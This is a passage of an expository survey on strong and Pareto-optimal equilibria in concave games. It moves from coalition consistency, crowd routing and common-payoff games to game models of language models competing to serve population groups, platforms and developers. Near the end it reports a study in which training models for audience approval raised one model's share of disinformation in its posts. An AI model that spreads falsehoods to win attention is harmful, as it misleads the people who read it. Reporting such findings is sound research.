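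The contest example also violates coalition consistency, even though its equilibrium is strong, so this sufficient condition for a strong equilibrium is not necessary. If x = (1, 1), each player's best reply is 5/8, so z would have to be (5/8, 5/8), where each player gets 3/8. Every weighted sum of their payoffs is higher at (1/2, 1/2), so z is not a best joint reply for the pair.

The condition is also very restrictive. The best joint choice for all the players does not depend on x, since there are no outsiders. If only one profile maximises the weighted sum of their payoffs, z must be that profile for every x, and each player's part of it must be a best reply to anything the others do. The condition can hold in other ways only when several profiles tie for the maximum. In matching pennies all profiles tie, because the equally weighted sum is always zero.

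Nessah and Tian say that their conditions are easy to check and that many economic games satisfy them. They apply their results to environmental externalities between countries or regions and to a simple oligopoly. The duopoly with a capacity of 2 per firm is coalition consistent, because each firm always wants to produce 2 and total profit is highest when both do. The original duopoly is not coalition consistent, because its only equilibrium is inefficient. Nessah and Tian also give a necessary and sufficient condition and a procedure for computing strong equilibria.

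With two players, it is easier to start by checking a particular equilibrium. Harris and Deng (2025), in *Applications of Variational Analysis to Strong Nash Equilibria*, show that when payoffs are jointly concave and differentiable, a Nash equilibrium is strong exactly when it satisfies the first-order condition for maximising some weighted sum of payoffs. This follows from the converse theorem in the section on dividing goods. The weights need to satisfy the condition only at that equilibrium, so the test does not show how players would reply at other profiles. The contest example also satisfies this condition once a range of slopes replaces the derivative at the kink.

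For more players, Harris and Deng give a sufficient condition, which is that every group includes a player whose payoff the group cannot raise by any joint move. That player has no reason to agree to a change. The contest example does not meet this condition, because either player could get 5/8 if the other left the contest.

They also propose an algorithm that repeatedly looks for a group whose members can all gain and changes their strategies in a direction that benefits them all. In their tests it often converged within ten steps, but it sometimes cycled even when a strong equilibrium existed. They state that if the algorithm converges, the limit is a strong equilibrium, but their proof is incomplete. It assumes that at the end of each step, the payoff has zero slope in the direction of the step. This need not be true when a player reaches the edge of their strategy set, which happens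 at every step of the paper's worked example.

In many situations only some groups can coordinate. Laraki (2014), in *Coalitional Nash Equilibria*, starts from a list of permitted groups and requires stability only against deviations by those groups. This is Nash equilibrium if the list contains only single players, and strong equilibrium if it contains every group. The usual existence condition for strong equilibrium is balancedness, which requires that when overlapping groups can each secure given payoffs for their members, all the players together can achieve those payoffs. Laraki's conditions combine balancedness with the quasi-concavity needed for Nash equilibrium.

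### A crowd choosing between resources

In some games with heavy externalities, every Nash equilibrium is strong. *A Hydraulic Approach to Equilibria of Resource Selection Games* (2014) studies a large crowd in which each person has a negligible effect and chooses one of the resources available to them, such as a road or a computer server. The cost of using a resource depends on how many people use it and never falls as more people join. If the costs are continuous, an equilibrium exists and every equilibrium is strong.

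A counting argument shows why no group can gain. Suppose a group changes its choices and every member does better than before. At the equilibrium, nobody could have done better by switching, so every resource that members now use must give its users a better result than it did, which means it has fewer users. But all the group's members are now on these resources, and nobody outside the group has moved, so the total number of people on them cannot have fallen.

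A strong equilibrium can still be quite wasteful. Suppose there are two roads. One always takes an hour, and the other takes a fraction of an hour equal to the fraction of travellers who use it. In one equilibrium, everybody takes the variable road and spends an hour travelling. If half of them switched to the other road, they would still travel for an hour, but the rest would need only half an hour. The equilibrium is strong because the people who switch gain nothing, but it is only weakly Pareto-optimal.

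*A Hydraulic Approach* proves that an equilibrium is also super strong if no resource's cost lies on a flat part of its cost curve. The one-hour road violates this condition because its cost never changes. If each additional user made that road even slightly slower, anyone who switched would lose, and the equilibrium would be Pareto-optimal. Splitting the crowd would still reduce the average journey from an hour to about 45 minutes, so a Pareto-optimal equilibrium can be far from the social optimum with equal weights.

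### Games with a common payoff

The simplest way to get an efficient equilibrium is to give all players the same payoff. As *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022) points out, such a game has a profile that is best for everybody, and this profile must be a Nash equilibrium. If a player could gain by deviating, the common payoff would rise above its maximum. The same is true of any group, so the profile is also a strong equilibrium. Continuous payoffs and compact strategy sets guarantee that a maximum exists, even without concavity.

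The payoffs can differ, as long as each is a positive multiple of the same function, plus a constant. Harris and Deng prove that if every payoff is a non-constant linear function of one shared quantity, every strong equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, not just weakly so. Their result also allows negative multiples, for players who want the shared quantity to be small.

Worse equilibria can remain, such as both players choosing B in Blume's coordination game. If strategy sets are convex and the common payoff u is differentiable and jointly concave, this cannot happen. At an equilibrium x*, no player can gain by moving alone, so each player's part of ∇u(x*)·(y − x*) is zero or less for every profile y. Here ∇u is the list of derivatives of u with respect to all the players' strategies. Joint concavity then gives

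u(y) ≤ u(x*) + ∇u(x*)·(y − x*) ≤ u(x*),

so every equilibrium is a social optimum.

This argument requires differentiable payoffs and can fail at a kink. Suppose two players choose efforts from 0 to 1 and both get min(x₁, x₂), like two people lifting a table that rises only as high as its lower end. The common payoff is jointly concave, and every profile (a, a) is an equilibrium, because a player who raises effort alone gains nothing and one who lowers it makes both worse off. But only (1, 1) is Pareto-optimal. At every other equilibrium, both players would gain if they raised effort together, whereas the kink in the contest game stops them from gaining by cutting effort together.

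An exactly common payoff is a special case, but players who nearly agree lose very little at equilibrium. If the ideal points in Rogawski's game are (0.49, 0.49) and (0.51, 0.51), each player gets −0.0004 at the equilibrium and would get −0.0002 halfway between the two points.

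## Language models choosing which groups to serve

A language model that runs a social media account will reflect some people's views more than others'. *LLM Active Alignment*, published in February 2026 by Tonghan Wang, Yuqi Pan, Xinyi Yang and three colleagues, treats the choice of whom to reflect as a concave game. The players are M language models, and the human population has D groups. Model m's strategy wₘ is a list of non-negative weights, one for each group, that add up to 1. A separate model imitates each group's answers, and a player's answers are the weighted mixture of these imitations. Like the mixed strategies of a finite game, these lists of weights form a convex, compact set.

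Each model's payoff has three parts:

uₘ = α s·wₘ − κ wₘ·Cwₘ − δ Σ wₘ·wⱼ,

where the sum runs over the other models j. The first part rewards a large audience, since s lists each group's share of the population. The second is a penalty for inconsistency. The matrix C records how far apart the groups' imitators are, on average, in the probabilities they give to the same answers, and each diagonal entry is the sum of the other entries in its row. The third part penalises overlap with other models. The coefficients α, κ and δ are positive and the same for every model, and a social media platform could change them through its ranking rules.

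The first and third parts are linear in a model's own weights, and the diagonal entries of C are large enough to make the second concave. The pure-strategy theorem therefore guarantees an equilibrium. If every model gives every group some weight, no model can gain by moving a little weight from one group to another, so its marginal payoff must be the same for all groups:

α s − 2κCwₘ − δ Σ wⱼ = λₘ**1**,

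where **1** is a list of ones. Except at a few exact ratios of δ to κ, the only solution is for all the models to choose the same weights,

w* = (2κC + (M − 1)δI)⁻¹(αs − λ***1**),

where I is the identity matrix and λ* makes the weights add up to 1. If this formula gives some group a weight of zero or less, the game has no interior equilibrium, and at least one model ignores at least one group.

The inconsistency penalty is the sum, over all pairs of groups, of the pair's disagreement times (wᵢ + wⱼ)², so, oddly, it penalizes even a model that serves a single group. If three groups all disagree with each other by c, the penalty is 2c for serving one group but only 4c/3 for serving all three equally. A penalty proportional to wᵢwⱼ would be zero for a model that serves one group, but it would make the payoff convex along the line between two groups, and the existence theorem would no longer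 apply.

### When every model ignores a group

The paper calls it political exclusion when every model ignores some group. In practice it counts a group as excluded if its weight in the interior equilibrium is below 0.05. In the experiments, the researchers estimate s and C and put them into the formula rather than having models interact. They fix one of the three coefficients at 1 and vary the other two.

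The experiments use three datasets. POLITICS has six groups, drawn from left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media, and CultureBank has five world regions. For both, the imitators are versions of Mistral-7B, an open model. The third dataset has five personality traits instead of groups of people, and its imitators are trained from eight open models.

Exclusion occurred across whole regions of the coefficient grid, not just at isolated points. On CultureBank, it mostly affected North America, while Africa, Asia and South America kept their weight. On the personality data, the excluded trait depended on the base model: neuroticism for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, conscientiousness for a DeepSeek model and openness for Qwen3-7B.

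A high κ pushes the weights of the groups that disagree most with the rest towards zero. If two groups disagree with each other less than half as much as each disagrees with a third, a model that minimised only the inconsistency penalty would give the third group no weight. A high α does the same to the groups with the smallest entries in s. The paper reports that neuroticism was the most prevalent trait but lost nearly all its weight as κ rose. However, the appendix calculates s from how well each imitator's answers match human answers in OpinionQA, a set of opinion-survey questions, so a large entry does not show that a trait is common.

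The table gives the share of coefficient settings in which exclusion occurs in the personality data. The ratio of the two reported rates shows how often an interior equilibrium exists.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Exclusion, all settings | Exclusion, where an interior equilibrium exists | Settings with an interior equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No | 0.51% | 1.13% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Yes | 4.54% | 5.04% | 90% |
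| Qwen3-7B | No | 0.21% | 0.23% | 91% |
| Mistral-7B | No | 0.21% | 0.22% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 3.72% | 4.07% | 91% |

The paper concludes that reasoning models make exclusion worse, but its exclusion rates omit every setting without an interior equilibrium. These make up 55 per cent of settings for Qwen3-4B and 10 per cent for its reasoning version. The paper omits them because it regards exclusion as inevitable there, but it may or may not occur, since one model may serve only the group that another leaves out. If exclusion were inevitable in these settings, counting them would make it far more common for the ordinary Qwen3-4B and reverse the comparison.

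The proposed remedy is to raise δ, the penalty for similarity. With the DeepSeek model, raising it from 0 to 1 removed most of the exclusion of conscientiousness. When δ is 0, the models do not affect each other, so the exclusion comes from each model's own payoff rather than from competition. Competition protects small groups in this formula, because the term (M − 1)δ grows with the number of models and makes the weights more equal. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, uses a different game and also finds that competitive markets favour diverse models.

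### Two models and two groups

The paper does not examine whether its equilibria are Pareto-optimal, but a small case is enough to test this. The numbers below are calculations from the paper's payoff formula, not results of its experiments. Suppose that two models compete for two groups with 70 and 30 per cent of the audience. With only two groups, the inconsistency penalty is the same for all weights, so we can drop it. Set α = 1, and let p and q be the weights that the two models give to the large group. The first model's payoff is then

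u₁ = 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) − δ[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)],

and its slope in p is 0.4 + δ − 2δq.

If the penalty is small, say δ = 0.3, the slope is at least 0.1 whatever the other model does, so both models serve only the large group and each earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If both gave the small group one sixth of their weight, each would earn about 0.417, so the only equilibrium is not even weakly Pareto-optimal, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If only one model made this change, its payoff would fall to 0.383 and the other's would rise to 0.45.

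Both models serve only the large group whenever δ is below 0.4. This is Pareto-optimal for them if δ is at most 0.2, because they then lose too little from the overlap to gain by avoiding it. When δ is between 0.2 and 0.4, both would gain if each gave the small group some weight.

With a larger penalty, δ = 1, the game has three equilibria. In the interior one, each model gives the large group a weight of 0.7, and the penalty of 0.58 cancels the audience reward, so both earn 0. In the other two, the models serve different groups, so there is no overlap and they earn 0.7 and 0.3. Both models earn more in these equilibria than in the interior one, and these equilibria are Pareto-optimal because no profile has a total payoff above 1.

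The closed-form solution finds only the interior equilibrium. Models that adjusted their weights gradually would be unlikely to stay there, because it is unstable in the same way as the mixed equilibrium of battle of the sexes.

In this example, the paper's measure would miss the complete exclusion of the small group. When δ is below 0.4, both models give the small group no weight, but there is no interior equilibrium to count. The measure would detect exclusion only when δ is between 0.4 and about 0.44, where the small group's weight in the interior equilibrium, 1/2 − 0.2/δ, is between 0 and 0.05. Above 0.4, there are also equilibria in which the models divide the groups. These are on the boundary, but every group has a model that serves it.

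### Why the models overlap too much

The overlap between two models lowers both their payoffs, but each model considers only its own loss. The total payoff contains the penalty for each pair twice. The conditions for an interior profile are therefore

α s − 2κCwₘ − δ Σ wⱼ = λₘ**1** at an equilibrium, and
α s − 2κCwₘ − 2δ Σ wⱼ = μₘ**1** at a social optimum with equal weights on the models,

where μₘ plays the same part as λₘ. With δ = 0.3 and both models serving only the large group, a model that starts to serve the small group loses 0.1 per unit of weight it moves, while the other gains 0.3.

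The same externality makes the closed-form equilibrium inefficient for any number of models and groups, unless it gives every group the same weight. If all the models shift a little weight from a group with more weight to one with less, they overlap less and all gain, just as both firms in the duopoly gain from a small joint cut in output.

A platform could correct for this by doubling the penalty. With an effective δ of 0.6, the interior equilibrium gives the small group one sixth of each model's weight. If the platform returned the extra charge in lump sums, each model would earn 0.417. This equilibrium passes the derivative test but is not a social optimum, because its total payoff is about 0.83, compared with 1 when the models divide the groups. Dividing the groups is also an equilibrium under the doubled penalty, but it leaves one model with 0.3, less than the 0.4 it earned originally,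 so that model would be worse off unless the other compensated it.

### The groups are not players

These comparisons count only the models' payoffs. To include the groups, we must also assume something about what they want. Suppose each group uses the model that gives it the most weight, and that weight is the group's payoff.

When δ = 0.3, moving from the equilibrium to weights of 5/6 and 1/6 helps both models and the small group, but it is no longer a Pareto improvement because the large group's payoff falls from 1 to 5/6. When δ = 1, moving from the interior equilibrium to dividing the groups between the models helps everybody, since the groups' payoffs rise from 0.7 and 0.3 to 1 each.

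Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, include users' choices in the game. Platforms select a model from a common pool, each group of users goes to the platform that serves it best, and platforms tied for best split the group equally. A platform's payoff is its share of users, weighted by the quality they receive.

Suppose one model has quality 1 for the large group and 0 for the small one, and a second model has the reverse. If two platforms both choose the first model, each earns 0.35. Switching to the second would earn 0.3, so neither switches. This equilibrium is Pareto-optimal for the platforms among their pure choices, because dividing the groups would leave one platform with 0.3. But the average quality for users is 0.7, and it would be 1 if the platforms divided the groups.

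Wei and colleagues state a general condition under which all platforms choose the same model. For these qualities, the condition is that the large group has at least two thirds of the users, regardless of the number of platforms. This is correct for two platforms but not for three. If three platforms all served a large group with a 0.7 share of the users, each would earn 0.7/3, or about 0.23, and any of them could earn 0.3 by serving the small group instead.

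A wider choice of models does not always help users in this market. In an example from Wei and colleagues, two platforms use different models and the average quality is 0.85. When a third model becomes available, both platforms adopt it, and the average falls to 0.84.

Groups can also respond in ways that change the game. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) cites work in which poorly served minorities stop using a system, which then has less data about them and serves them even worse. *LLM Active Alignment*, by contrast, keeps the audience shares in s fixed. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), the groups themselves are the players, and a majority and a minority each decide what preferences to report to a system that combines their reports. That game has no pure-strategy equilibrium if the groups are nearly equal in size and want nearly opposite things.

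### Do the payoffs describe deployed systems?

A strategy in *LLM Active Alignment* is one fixed mixture for every user, but deployed assistants adapt to each user. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, randomly varying the user's politics. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT agreed with users on both sides, Google's Gemma declined to take a position with anyone, and xAI's Grok accommodated only conservatives. Anthropic's Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time, but almost never with other users. A single fixed mixture cannot represent these policies, and the game does not let a model decline to take a position.

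Personalisation weakens the trade-off between groups, because a model that recognises its user can give each group different answers. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies providers who want to influence what users do, and users who choose the provider that helps them most. Its two main results assume that each user's interests are close to a positively weighted combination of the providers' interests concerning that user. If providers can treat each user separately, every user does about as well in every equilibrium as they would with a provider that shared their goals but had only the information common to all the providers. If providers must offer everybody the same policy, there can be equilibria in which they reveal almost nothing useful.

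Developers also probably cannot choose their weights freely. The social network Gab built its chatbot Arya for conservatives, but in a Washington Post test Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The article suggests that Grok's left-leaning answers come from training on the same data as other chatbots, or on their outputs. Some developers also have political aims that the payoff omits. Anthropic, for example, tests its models for even-handedness and publishes the results, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

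The imitators may also represent the groups poorly. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) finds that when a prompt asks a model to answer as a member of a different demographic group, its answers change by less than 2 per cent of their error. *LLM Active Alignment* trains its imitators on data from each group, which may work better than a prompt alone.

Developers compete, though perhaps for something other than groups of users. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who invest in skills such as coding and mathematics. Each developer's payoff is the rate at which users prefer its model to a rival's, minus the cost of investment. Under suitable conditions, this is also a concave game with a pure-strategy equilibrium.

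Its equilibria can be inefficient for the developers too. One developer's win is another's loss, so the average win rate is always 1/2. If identical developers all invest the same positive amount in equilibrium, each gets 1/2 minus its cost, but each would get 1/2 if nobody invested. Users benefit from the better models, but again they are not players.

Raman and colleagues also examine ratings from LM Arena, a site where people compare models. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models narrowed by 53 per cent. But some developers kept their strengths and weaknesses. In 29 of 104 developer–category pairs, the ratings were consistently above or below what the developer's overall level would predict. These categories are mostly types of task, so the ratings do not show whether developers serve different groups of people.

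Competition for attention can also change what models say, regardless of which group they serve. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models on the reactions of simulated audiences. With one training method, a Qwen model's win rate for social media posts rose by 7.5 percentage points, while the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. The same method also made a Llama model more popular, but its disinformation rate fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. The payoff in *LLM Active Alignment* would be the same for a false post and a true one if they appealed to the same groups.
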